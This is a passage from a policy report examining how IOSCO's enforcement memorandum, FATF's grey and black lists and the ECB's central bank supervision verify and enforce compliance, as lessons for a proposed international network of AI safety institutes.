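IOSCO's secretariat checks that the application is complete and passes it to one of seven verification teams, made up of officials from other signatories with enforcement experience. The team compares each answer with the law the applicant cites and usually has follow-up questions, so the process can take several months. The applicant sees a draft report and may respond. A Screening Group then makes a recommendation to the chairs of IOSCO's board, its emerging-markets committee and the group that monitors the memorandum. These three chairs decide, and a disappointed applicant can ask the board to review the decision.

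The screening teams check only that the law grants the powers, not whether the regulator has ever used them or has the staff to do so. IOSCO also warns applicants that the teams are not experts in their legislation. In this respect the screening is no more thorough than a Basel review of national rules. But a country with a bad Basel grade is still a full member of the Committee, whereas a securities regulator that fails the screening cannot sign the memorandum and so cannot make requests under it.

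A regulator that does not meet the requirements learns which parts of its law are the problem. If it promises to seek changes, IOSCO puts it on a waiting list called Appendix B. The regulator can then show its government the specific legal defects and the benefit of fixing them.

A network of AI institutes could set the same condition and admit only those that can compel developers to hand over records, which most institutes cannot do. Such a network would start very small, as IOSCO's did with eight signatories in its first year.

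### How many countries changed their laws

IOSCO gradually increased the pressure on regulators to sign the agreement. An early resolution required new members with primary responsibility for securities regulation to sign. Existing members had until 1 January 2013 to do so, after which IOSCO would list non-signatories on a public watch list. It also offered non-signatories technical help and political support.

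In September 2013 IOSCO went further and barred non-signatories from nominating anyone for leadership posts. They also faced suspension from the committees that write policy, and DerivSource reported that they would lose their votes from 30 September 2014. IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents’ Committee* (2013) also added the entry condition to the by-laws but let existing ordinary members stay.

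Some jurisdictions also gave others commercial reasons to join. Markets Media reported in 2013 that Hong Kong expected foreign companies seeking a listing to be incorporated somewhere with reasonable regulatory cooperation. India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the memorandum or a bilateral agreement with India.

The waiting list gives the best idea of how many countries changed their laws. In 2010, 67 regulators had qualified and another 43 still had legal obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* reports that South Korea and Uruguay had just moved from the waiting list to full status. Global Custodian reported that the number of regulators committed to legal changes had fallen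 to 23 by September 2013, when Vietnam and Andorra signed after changing their laws. At the end of 2024 it was six.

A regulator on the list can sign only after showing it has obtained the missing powers, so the fall from 43 to six suggests that dozens of countries changed their laws. The exact number is uncertain because regulators may have joined the list or given up in the meantime.

Why they did it is less clear. About half of the fall came before the 2013 restrictions took effect, so losing votes cannot be the whole explanation. The deadline had been approaching for years, and the FSB was counting a signature as full compliance with the securities part of its own test. *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators* (2017), a fact sheet from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, credits the memorandum itself with giving countries an incentive to pass the laws they lacked.

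### How Australia got evidence from six countries

In 2010 and 2011 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) investigated Oswyn de Silva, a former fund manager at Macquarie Bank. He had traded offshore on inside information for a gross profit of about A$1.41 million. Six foreign regulators helped ASIC under the memorandum, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU ten years of enhancing cross border enforcement cooperation* (2012).

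Under the memorandum, ASIC handles such a case by writing to the foreign regulator's contact office and describing the facts, the Australian law that the suspect may have broken, the records it wants and why they would help. It can also ask for precautions in collecting them. If the matter is urgent, ASIC can telephone first and send the signed request afterwards.

When ASIC, Australia's securities regulator, requests records under the agreement, the foreign regulator searches its own files, then uses its domestic powers to make the bank or broker hand over the records. If ASIC wants a witness questioned, local officials normally do it, though ASIC staff may sit in and supply questions where local law permits. ASIC can use the material in court for the purposes stated in its request, but it needs the foreign regulator's consent to use it for anything unrelated.

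In the de Silva case, ASIC obtained civil restraining orders and a criminal conviction in less than seven months.

Australian officials need no authority abroad for any of this. Yet ASIC gets documents about particular trades from inside foreign firms, which is closer to an inspection than anything in the Basel Committee's rule reviews. The main difference from an inspectorate is that the firm's own national regulator collects the evidence.

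The country that helps may also benefit. In 2012 the Italian regulator penalised the head of a Brazilian investment bank for insider trading, after its Brazilian counterpart helped to notify him formally. The bank was preparing a large public offering at the time. Using information from Italy, the Brazilian regulator ordered an updated prospectus and gave small investors who had reserved shares five days to withdraw.

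### Growth in requests and evidence of an effect

The memorandum had 131 signatories in February, according to IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026). Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that Belize's regulator has since signed. The number of countries is somewhat smaller because some have more than one signatory. India, for example, has a separate signatory for its international financial centres.

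Regulators exchanged information under the memorandum 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation* (2022). In 2024 IOSCO counted 6,359 exchanges, including those under an enhanced version of the memorandum.

Much of this growth may simply reflect the larger membership. Exchanges roughly quadrupled between 2010, when there were just over 1,600, and 2024. Over the same period the number of signatories rose from 67 to 130, so the number of possible pairs went from

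67 × 66 ÷ 2 = 2,211

to

130 × 129 ÷ 2 = 8,385,

which is also roughly a fourfold increase. The comparison is crude, since most pairs probably exchange nothing in a given year, but it gives little reason to think that the average pair now cooperates more than it did in 2010.

There is better evidence that the exchanges matter. Because regulators joined at different times, *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) could use their entry dates to estimate the memorandum's effect. It found that cross-border enforcement increased and that it became cheaper for dealers to stand ready to buy and sell shares in the participating countries. *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes* (Silvers, 2018) had earlier found signs that the memorandum helped the SEC pursue foreign cases and that companies' financial reporting improved as a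 result.

Since many countries changed their laws to sign, some of the effect may come from the new laws and not from the information sharing. That is still a success for the network if those countries would not have passed the laws otherwise.

### The enhanced agreement

By the mid-2010s, investigators often needed phone and internet records, which the original memorandum did not cover. IOSCO adopted an enhanced version in 2016 and opened it to applications the next year. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* lists the additional powers. Signatories must be able to obtain auditors' working papers and penalise a witness who fails to appear. They must also freeze assets for a foreign regulator or, if they can't, help it use the local procedure. Upper-tier signatories can also obtain subscriber records from phone and internet companies, and financial firms' recordings of their own calls.

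Civil-liberties concerns evidently shaped the limits on the powers the agreement demands. It does not require anyone to intercept calls or require phone companies to keep records for a minimum period, and a witness who appears may still refuse to answer.

Relatively few regulators have signed the enhanced memorandum. It had 30 signatories in May 2025, including three that joined that month, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). The original memorandum had 67 signatories eight years after its launch, more than twice as many as the enhanced version had after the same time. The SEC joined the enhanced version's upper tier in 2019, but ASIC had qualified only for the lower tier in 2018.

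IOSCO has set up a working group to find out why members are slow to apply for the enhanced version of the agreement. One plausible reason is that IOSCO imposes no penalty for staying out. Another is that a legislature may hesitate to give a securities regulator access to phone records, whatever IOSCO does.

### Refusals and breaches that nobody suspects

A regulator has to suspect something before it can request information. The memorandum does not provide for routine reports on firms or trades, and IOSCO does not monitor markets itself. Signatories promise reasonable efforts to send useful information without a request, but a regulator that has missed a fraud, or prefers to ignore it, will not report it.

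Regulators make separate agreements for continuing supervision. In October the SEC and its French counterpart agreed to share supervisory information about investment firms that operate across the border, as EconoTimes' *SEC and French AMF agree framework for cross-border fund supervision* (2026) reports.

A regulator may also refuse a request if helping would break domestic law, if the request does not follow the memorandum's rules or, in most cases, if the same people already face prosecution at home for the same facts. The broadest ground for refusal is "public interest or essential national interest", which the memorandum does not define. A government could easily claim that this ground covers its leading AI laboratory. The regulator must give reasons and consult the regulator that asked, but no court or arbitrator can overrule the refusal.

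The memorandum also does not settle which regulator should bring a case when misconduct affects several markets. *International Enforcement Cooperation in Cases of Cross-Border Market Misconduct* (2020), a law article, warns that when regulators enforce their own rules at the same time, they can leave overlaps and gaps.

If a signatory stops cooperating, another can complain to the group that monitors the memorandum. IOSCO can then set a deadline, order a full peer review, publish the failure, or suspend or expel the regulator. In October 2024 it introduced a handbook with time limits for handling such cases. A signatory can leave by giving 30 days' notice.

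### IOSCO's reviews of how members apply its standards

IOSCO separately reviews how members apply its wider standards for securities regulation. Its Assessment Committee organises reviews of whether countries have implemented particular principles, and thematic reviews of whether implementation leads to consistent results on a single topic.

A review of the first kind, published in April 2025, covered how regulators in 55 jurisdictions watch for risks to the financial system and decide which activities to regulate. It found a high level of implementation. Gaps, such as unclear responsibilities, were mostly in emerging markets. A more critical thematic review of market surveillance in 34 jurisdictions, published that February, found that most authorities had put the recommendations into practice. However, some lacked the technology or organisation to monitor their markets effectively, and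 many could not map their ability to follow trading across borders. Examining statutes alone would probably have missed both problems.

IOSCO's first review of crypto regulation covered 20 jurisdictions and ten of its 18 recommendations. Reviewers relied heavily on members' own answers to a survey and several rounds of follow-up questions. They found significant progress overall, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reviews implementation of recommendations for crypto and digital asset markets* (2025). One of the review's leaders, quoted by Mondo Visione, stressed that regulators need to share information proactively when they authorise and supervise firms, as well as in enforcement cases.

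IOSCO planned further reviews for 2026 of its enforcement principles and of how signatories interpret the memorandum. The second of these could begin to show whether regulators that passed the screening on paper use their powers when a foreign regulator asks.

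## The Financial Action Task Force and peer review backed by a market penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, already grades countries on how they use their legal powers, under a method it adopted in 2013. It also publishes lists of countries that do badly. Unlike the FSB's list, these may lead foreign banks to avoid doing business with the countries named.

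The Group of Seven created FATF in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits, and FATF issued its 40 recommendations a year later. It took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, describes a voluntary body with 39 members, no treaty and a staff of about 65 in Paris. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies. FATF's members are governments, not individual regulators, but like the other networks it sets non-binding standards, relies on each country to implement them and uses peer review.

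### Grading results as well as laws

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations. According to U4's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015), each review takes about a year, and someone from FATF's secretariat leads a team of assessors from other member countries.

The assessors first compare the country's laws with each of the 40 recommendations and grade them from "non-compliant" to "compliant", much as in a Basel review. They then visit the country and judge 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, whether the state confiscates criminals' money and whether supervisors make banks check their customers. They rate the country's effectiveness on each outcome from low to high. FATF treats these results as the main part of the evaluation. According to its *Mutual Evaluations*, the country has to prove that its system works.

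A country could have a large drug trade and a strict law against money laundering, yet convict nobody under that law in five years. FATF could give it the best grade for the law and the worst for prosecutions. A Basel team would have graded only the law. FATF's second set of ratings comes closer to an outcome test, which checks what regulated firms actually do or report rather than the rules they are under. The FSB's reviewers also look at practice but don't grade it.

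The assessors still have no right to search a bank's files, and they rely heavily on evidence the government chooses to present. Nobody knows how much laundering goes undetected, so a long list of convictions could mean good policing or a lot of crime.

### What a listing asks of banks

A country with poor enough results goes to a separate review group and normally has about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF's members can put it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The government commits to an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for countries that have more serious failings and are not fixing them.

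| List | Countries in 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 22 in June, including Bulgaria, Kenya, Monaco and Vietnam | No extra checks on transactions |
| Black, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence: closer checks on customers and their money |
| Black, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Measures that restrict financial dealings |

FATF cannot give orders to banks, so national authorities pass on its decisions. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial-crime office told American institutions to consider FATF's lists when reviewing their procedures, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

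The grey list works more indirectly. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments, but notes that FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence. A bank that misses a money launderer risks a large fine at home. If it earns little in a listed country, dropping its customers there may be cheaper than checking them. Dropping customers for this reason is known as de-risking. The listed country's government can't easily lobby FATF to end the practice, because FATF did not tell the banks to do it.

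To leave the grey list, a country has to carry out its plan and pass an inspection visit. FATF listed Monaco in June 2024. Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but assessors still had to confirm them on site (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

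### Evidence that listing changes laws

The best-known study, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) by political scientist Julia Morse, examines whether listing led countries to criminalize terrorist financing. The main sample in the article's appendix has 132 countries, 72 of which criminalized it during the period studied.

Morse used a survival model, which at each date compares the countries that have not yet criminalised terrorist financing. The hazard ratio for listing is around nine in most versions, and the lowest in the appendix is 5.8. With a ratio of nine, if an unlisted country had a 1% chance of criminalising terrorist financing in a given month, a similar listed country would have about a 9% chance. The fuller versions control for factors including government capacity, democracy and the risk of terrorism. The effect was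 larger in countries with closer ties to international markets, as one would expect if governments feared losing business.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. FATF lists countries for gaps in their laws and keeps them listed until they fill those gaps, so listed countries have more to fix and precise instructions for fixing it. They may also act out of embarrassment, or because listing brings technical help. But many listed countries did change their laws. Of the 57 countries listed by June 2016, FATF had removed 46, typically after about three years, and all but one of those for significant changes in policy. The Basel Committee did not succeed in changing the EU's exemption for derivatives.

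### Whether listed countries lose capital

Morse argues that governments act because banks move money out of listed countries. She estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by roughly 15%. As a check, she reran the analysis as if the countries had been listed in 2006–2008, before the actual listings, and found no fall in lending. This means the listed countries were probably not already losing loans for some other reason.

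An IMF working paper found a much broader effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, started with quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data left 81 countries for the main estimates, 28 of them grey-listed at some point. In simplified form, their model is

capital inflow = α × grey-listing + controls + country effect + error.

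Grey-listing equals 1 in the quarters around the announcement and 0 otherwise, so α is the change in inflows that goes with being listed. Choosing the controls is difficult because interest rates, commodity prices and much else also move capital. Kida and Paetzold used an algorithm to pick, from 2,842 candidates, the controls that helped predict either inflows or grey-listing, then ran an ordinary regression with those included.

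Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of GDP or slightly more. The estimated total fall shrinks to 4.8% if the window is one quarter either side of the announcement instead of three. Only about 0.7% of the observations involve a grey-listing, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the estimate. Inflows also recovered quickly, which suggests that some investors had only postponed their decisions.

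A newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. It found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the listing itself has an effect, because a country's laws and economy rarely change much on the day of an announcement.

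Both papers measure flows against quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF paper's estimate means a loss of

0.076 × 25 = $1.9 billion a quarter,

and the newer one means a loss of about $0.3–0.65 billion.

Grey-listing also appears to have a modest effect on payments. A 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, used data from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and found that other countries sent 7–10% fewer payments to a country after its grey-listing. There was no consistent change in the payments the listed country sent abroad.

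Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question the market explanation and doubt that there is any systematic loss. Morse's regression on bank lending used only 656 observations, because many countries lacked data on inflation, debt or other controls. Without the controls, the sample grows to 2,680 and the estimated fall shrinks to 2 or 3%, which could easily be chance. Leaving out the controls has its own risks, but the fall was also not significant when missing data were filled in with estimates. Banks may have better information than FATF's lists provide, since they can buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual customers.

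*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), from La Trobe University in Australia, partly reconciles these results. It found negative links between listing and economic measures mainly in 2008–2015, and some positive links later. The studies cover different flows and years, but a modest fall in inflows seems more likely to me than no effect or a fall as large as the one the IMF paper found.

The threat of being listed may work even if the actual loss is small, because governments only have to expect a loss. According to the La Trobe summary, businesses and civil society groups have used the prospect of economic harm to push governments to comply, and governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. If the threat works mainly through this expectation, its effect could fade once finance ministries notice that listed countries suffer little harm.

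### New laws without less crime

None of this shows that listing reduces money laundering. Zerden points out that Morse's book on the subject does not test whether it does, and Lagarda and Verastegui say the same of their own results.

There is reason to doubt that the laws FATF recommends work well in practice. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states are at least largely compliant with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss bank revealed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires. Morse found many new laws against terrorist financing, but FATF's own 2025 survey found major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting it in nearly 70% of the jurisdictions FATF had assessed, according to Wealth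 Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

Countries also return to the list. Eight of the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had been listed and removed between 2010 and 2016: Angola, Bolivia, Kenya, Kuwait, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. Some may have let their reforms lapse, while others may have kept their new laws but failed the tougher test of whether those laws work, which FATF introduced after many of the early listings.

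That test is FATF's main answer to the criticism that countries comply only on paper. A new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, extends this approach. FATF will review countries more often, focus on the biggest risks and follow up on results, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness*.

### Poor countries, powerful members and Russia

FATF has listed 87 countries, and nearly all those now listed are in the Global South, as Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* points out. Poor countries have fewer officials to prepare for an evaluation and depend more on foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40–70% of it reversed after a country left the list. Once a foreign bank has closed its accounts in a small market, it may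 have little reason to return.

FATF has formally replied that grey-listing does not require anyone to cut ties. In October 2024 it also decided to prioritize for listing its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It now considers the least developed countries for listing only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years to improve instead of one. The change applies to the new round, so it is too early to see much effect. It should reduce the harm to poor countries, but it does not change how foreign banks treat the countries that FATF still lists.

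The new priorities also respond to complaints about favouritism. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warned that member states were politicising the lists. Morse found that at least 18 official allies of the United States have been on the grey list, which counts against the cruder version of this complaint. FATF has also disciplined its own members, including Turkey. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, which Austria then abolished.

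Yet neither China nor any Group of Seven country was listed between 2010 and 2016 or in June 2026. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. A single bad rating is not enough for a listing, so leaving the United States off the list need not have been favouritism. Still, FATF offers no example of a market penalty against the United States or China, the countries that matter most for a limit on frontier AI.

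FATF's treatment of Russia is harder to explain. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FATF barred it from leadership and advisory roles but did not expel it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the war, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia. As of June 2026, Russia was on neither the blacklist nor the grey list. FATF can argue that its lists are for countries that fail to control illicit finance, and that using them to punish an invasion would confirm critics' claims that the lists are politicised. Suspension also has a drawback for the network, because Russia no longer takes part in FATF's meetings, although it is still bound to the standards through a regional body.

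## Why the euro area replaced a network of bank supervisors with a central one

The euro area is the main place where governments replaced a network of financial regulators with something close to an inspectorate. Since November 2014 the ECB has supervised the largest banks directly, and it can send inspectors into them to examine their books. The national supervisors it took over from had coordinated under EU law, which gave them firmer rules than the Basel Committee has, but they still missed large losses.

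### Coordination before 2014

Until 2011 the EU's national supervisors coordinated through the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which could only give advice and issue non-binding guidelines. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced it in January 2011, has a stronger mandate but does not supervise any bank itself. Its technical rules become binding once the European Commission adopts them, and it can attend the colleges of supervisors, where the authorities responsible for a cross-border bank meet to discuss that bank.

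The heads of the national supervisors sat on the main board of the European Banking Authority (EBA), and EU law required them to act solely in the interest of the EU as a whole. But at a February 2013 meeting that auditors attended, most of them stated national positions, according to the European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014). The auditors also found that several colleges, the groups of supervisors responsible for a cross-border bank, spent more time on procedure than on the bank's risks. The EBA could settle some disputes between supervisors with a binding decision, but only if they asked it to, and none had by the time of the audit.

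### The stress test that Dexia passed

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a recession. In 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) ran one for 91 banks in 21 countries, with a pass mark of 5% core capital relative to risk-weighted assets. The ECB designed the recession, the banks calculated their own results and the national supervisors checked them. Five EBA employees and ten experts on loan from national authorities then compared the figures. They had no direct access to the banks, and the whole exercise was limited to four months. The test did not examine whether loans were worth what the banks claimed, and it left out liquidity.

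On 15 July the EBA announced that eight banks had failed and were short of €2.5 billion between them. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ranked 13th out of 91. Less than three months later Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it, and other banks that had passed soon needed help too:

| Bank | Result in the 2011 test | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia | Ranked 13th of 91 | Restructuring in October 2011, with state guarantees of up to €90 billion |
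| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% core capital after stress | Nationalisation in May 2012 and a request for €19 billion |
| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | 7% after stress | Nationalisation in early 2013, after heavy property losses |
| NLB and NKBM (Slovenia) | No shortfall | €2.4 billion from the state after a review in late 2013 |

Bankia's failure is probably more telling than Dexia's, the best-known case, because Bankia's figures were wrong. The bank first reported a profit of €309 million for 2011, then revised it to a loss of €4.3 billion. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, so a stress test that left out liquidity could have missed the danger even if every figure was right.

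The EBA defended itself by pointing to the limits of its powers. In its reply to the auditors, quoted by FIRSTonline, it blamed the design of the monetary union, which had neither an integrated supervisor nor a common financial safety net. But the network could get results when heads of government backed it, although it still relied on the banks' own valuations. In October 2011 euro-area leaders supported a plan to strengthen the banks, and the EBA told banks to reach 9% core capital by June 2012. Banks improved their capital position by more than €200 billion.

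### Why national supervisors had reason to be lenient

Between 2008 and 2012 the Commission approved €5 trillion of state support for the financial sector, equal to about 40% of the EU's annual GDP. Most of it was guarantees and new capital. The EU had no fund that could put capital directly into a bank. If a supervisor exposed a large loss and private investors would not cover it, the supervisor's own government had to. In a country with weak public finances, the rescue could raise the government's borrowing costs, which weakened its banks further. The United States had public money in place before its stress tests, so American supervisors could report a shortfall without starting this cycle.

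Supervisors may also protect large national banks because they have worked with them for years or want them to compete abroad. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found signs of this in Germany. Before the ECB took over, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for loans to the same company. Yet the larger banks' loss rates on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher.

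They did not find similar favours for banks with heavy losses. This suggests that the favours in Germany came more from closeness between supervisors and big banks than from fear of admitting losses. But Germany could afford to rescue its banks, so that fear was probably weaker there than in Spain or Slovenia.

### The ECB's powers and its reliance on national staff

In June 2012 euro-area leaders decided to "break the vicious circle between banks and states" by creating a banking union. They began with the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), made up of the ECB and the national supervisors. The ECB directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets and some smaller ones that matter to their home economies. In 2016 these banks formed 129 groups with over €21 trillion in assets. National supervisors kept responsibility for about 3,200 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the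 supervision of any of them if it sees a need.

The ECB grants and withdraws the licences of all these banks, large and small. It can demand information and fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking EU rules, whereas the IAEA has no comparable power to punish. ECB inspectors can enter a large bank's premises, unannounced if necessary, although the ECB has to notify the national supervisor first. In 2025 the ECB used legally binding measures against severe weaknesses that inspections had revealed.

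Much of the work still falls to national officials. A joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff, with an ECB coordinator, oversees each large bank. In a second audit, in 2016, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had led only 29 of the 235 inspections in the first ten months of 2015. National authorities supplied 92% of the inspectors, and someone from the bank's home or host supervisor led most of the inspections. The joint teams had requested 576 inspections that year, but the ECB approved 250, partly because it and the national authorities were short of staff.

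National authorities have some influence over how much scrutiny their banks get, because they decide how many staff to lend to the ECB, and those staff still have superiors at home. The auditors worried that these officials would put national work first. The ECB's inspection division could ask for changes to the substance of an inspection report, but the head of the inspection could refuse.

The auditors had trouble checking the ECB as well. It withheld inspection reports and the minutes of its supervisory board, among other things, so they could only partly judge whether it was running the system efficiently.

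### What the 2014 assessment uncovered

The ECB checked the banks' condition before taking responsibility for them. Its *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) covers 130 banks that together held about 82% of the banking assets in the participating countries. The ECB first reviewed what the banks' assets were worth at the end of 2013, then ran a stress test that started from the corrected values.

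The first stage was what the 2011 test had lacked. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and records a loan of 10 to a property developer as healthy. Reviewers open the file and find that the developer is months behind on payments and that the building would sell for 6. The bank should have set aside 4 for the loss. Ignoring tax and the small change in risk-weighted assets,

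capital ratio = (12 − 4) ÷ 100 = 8%,

down from 12%.

National authorities still did most of the reviewing, but neither a bank's usual auditor nor its day-to-day supervisor could work on its review, and about 100 people at the ECB compared the results across countries. The reviewers examined more than 119,000 borrowers. The ECB queried around 50,000 of their files line by line, and the national teams changed 22,000 of them. At one bank, 12.3% of the borrowers classed as healthy showed at least two warning signs, compared with 3% across all the banks. After the ECB challenged the classifications, the bank's figure fell to 6.3%.

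In total the reviewers cut asset values by €47.5 billion, including €12 billion in Italy, €7.6 billion in Greece and €6.7 billion in Germany. They also added €135.9 billion to the stock of non-performing loans and similar exposures, meaning those where the borrower is far behind or unlikely to repay in full. The capital shortfall grew as the ECB added what the reviewers had found:

| Calculation | Shortfall |
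|---|---|
| Stress test using the banks' original asset values | €11.2 billion |
| Stress test starting from the corrected values | €21.9 billion |
| The same, with projected losses also corrected | €24.6 billion |

The shortfall was spread across 25 banks. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank, had reported a core capital ratio of 10.2%. The file review lowered it to 7%, below the 8% pass mark, even before the simulated recession. Many of the 25 had raised capital during 2014, which left 13 banks needing another €9.5 billion.

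Not all of the €47.5 billion was hidden losses. Accounting rules often allow several ways to value a loan, and the ECB applied one to every bank, so many of the corrected banks had broken no rule. The sum was only about 0.2% of the banks' total assets and roughly 5% of their capital. At a press conference on the results, the ECB said €37 billion of the corrections had not produced a shortfall. On the other hand, the ECB had announced the assessment in October 2013, more than two months before the date it examined, so banks had time to record losses themselves.

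The table is still strong evidence for the value of examining banks' files. Checking the assets more than doubled the shortfall that the stress test would otherwise have found, even though national supervisors were already responsible for these banks.

### Whether the central supervisor is stricter

The €30 billion threshold gives researchers a useful comparison, because many companies borrow both from a bank that moved to the ECB and from one that stayed with the national supervisor. If a company becomes riskier, both banks should raise its risk weight. Haselmann and colleagues used German loan data to measure the difference that remains:

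effect = change at the ECB-supervised bank − change at the nationally supervised bank.

In an invented example, the ECB-supervised bank raises its risk weight for a company from 42% to 51%, while the other bank raises its own from 50% to 52%. The effect is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points, which is about the average in the study. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, this effect adds 0.56 to the capital required for a loan of 100. Banks under the ECB also raised their estimates of the same companies' chance of default by 4.1% relative to the other banks. The ECB-supervised banks' actual loan losses did not change, so riskier loan terms are unlikely to explain the increase.

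Large banks differ from small ones in many ways, and regulators introduced other rules for them in the same period. A second comparison partly avoids this problem. A bank with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area has more foreign officials on its joint team than a similar bank whose subsidiaries are outside the euro area. Banks with fewer home-country supervisors on their teams reported higher risk weights. This suggests that strictness depends partly on who supervises, even when the legal powers are identical.

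Studies of other countries point the same way. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, combined loan records from 15 countries, including some outside the euro area, for 2012 to 2017. In simplified form, their model is

lending = a × ECB supervision + b × risky borrower + c × (ECB supervision × risky borrower) + controls + error.

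One study of bank lending to risky borrowers concludes that ECB supervision tends to reduce risk-taking, and links the effect to national supervisors' skills and resources, among other things. Three of its five authors worked at the ECB. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?*, which compared 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018, also found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk more than the others.

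The central supervisor has been stricter, but not always better informed. In the German data, the spread of default estimates from ECB-supervised banks fell by 6% relative to the other banks, and their models became worse at predicting which borrowers would default on safer loans. Haselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the distant supervisor knows less about the banks than the local one did.

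Some of the risk also moved to smaller banks, which took on more of the risky borrowers. Banks supervised by the ECB cut lending to the same company by about 10% more than other banks did. Companies that had relied on the larger banks ended up with lower sales and fewer employees. The shift may be tolerable because a small bank is easier to close than a large one, but small banks also tend to have less sophisticated risk management.

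The EBA still coordinates stress tests across the EU, and complaints about them have continued. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors criticised a test whose simulated shock fell mainly on large economies that had done well in the last recession, rather than on the countries the crisis had hurt most (City A.M., *European banking stress tests too soft, auditor group warns*).

### Why governments gave up the power

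The euro countries already shared a currency and a central bank, so a banking crisis in one of them threatened the rest. The ECB was also lending to banks whose condition it could not check for itself. EU countries outside the euro did not have to join the Single Supervisory Mechanism, but Bulgaria and Croatia did in 2020, while preparing to adopt the euro.

The question became urgent when Spain and Cyprus asked for financial help in June 2012, days before leaders agreed to create the central supervisor. The leaders promised that once it existed, the euro area's rescue fund could put capital directly into banks. Germany and other likely contributors did not want to pay for losses that another country's supervisor had overlooked, so governments that needed help had to accept a central supervisor as one of the conditions.

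The EU could also centralize supervision without negotiating a new treaty, because its existing one let governments give supervisory tasks to the ECB by unanimous vote. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and banks can challenge the ECB's decisions in the EU's courts. One German public bank, Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, did so, arguing that it was safe enough to stay under national supervision, but lost. The ECB enforces EU banking law but cannot change it, so the EU's departures from Basel III remained.

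Euro area governments shared a currency, a rescue fund and a court, but they still moved to a central supervisor for banks only after a crisis had made the network of national supervisors very expensive. The United States and China share neither a currency nor a rescue fund, and they have no common court to settle a dispute over an inspection.

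## What the international network of AI institutes does

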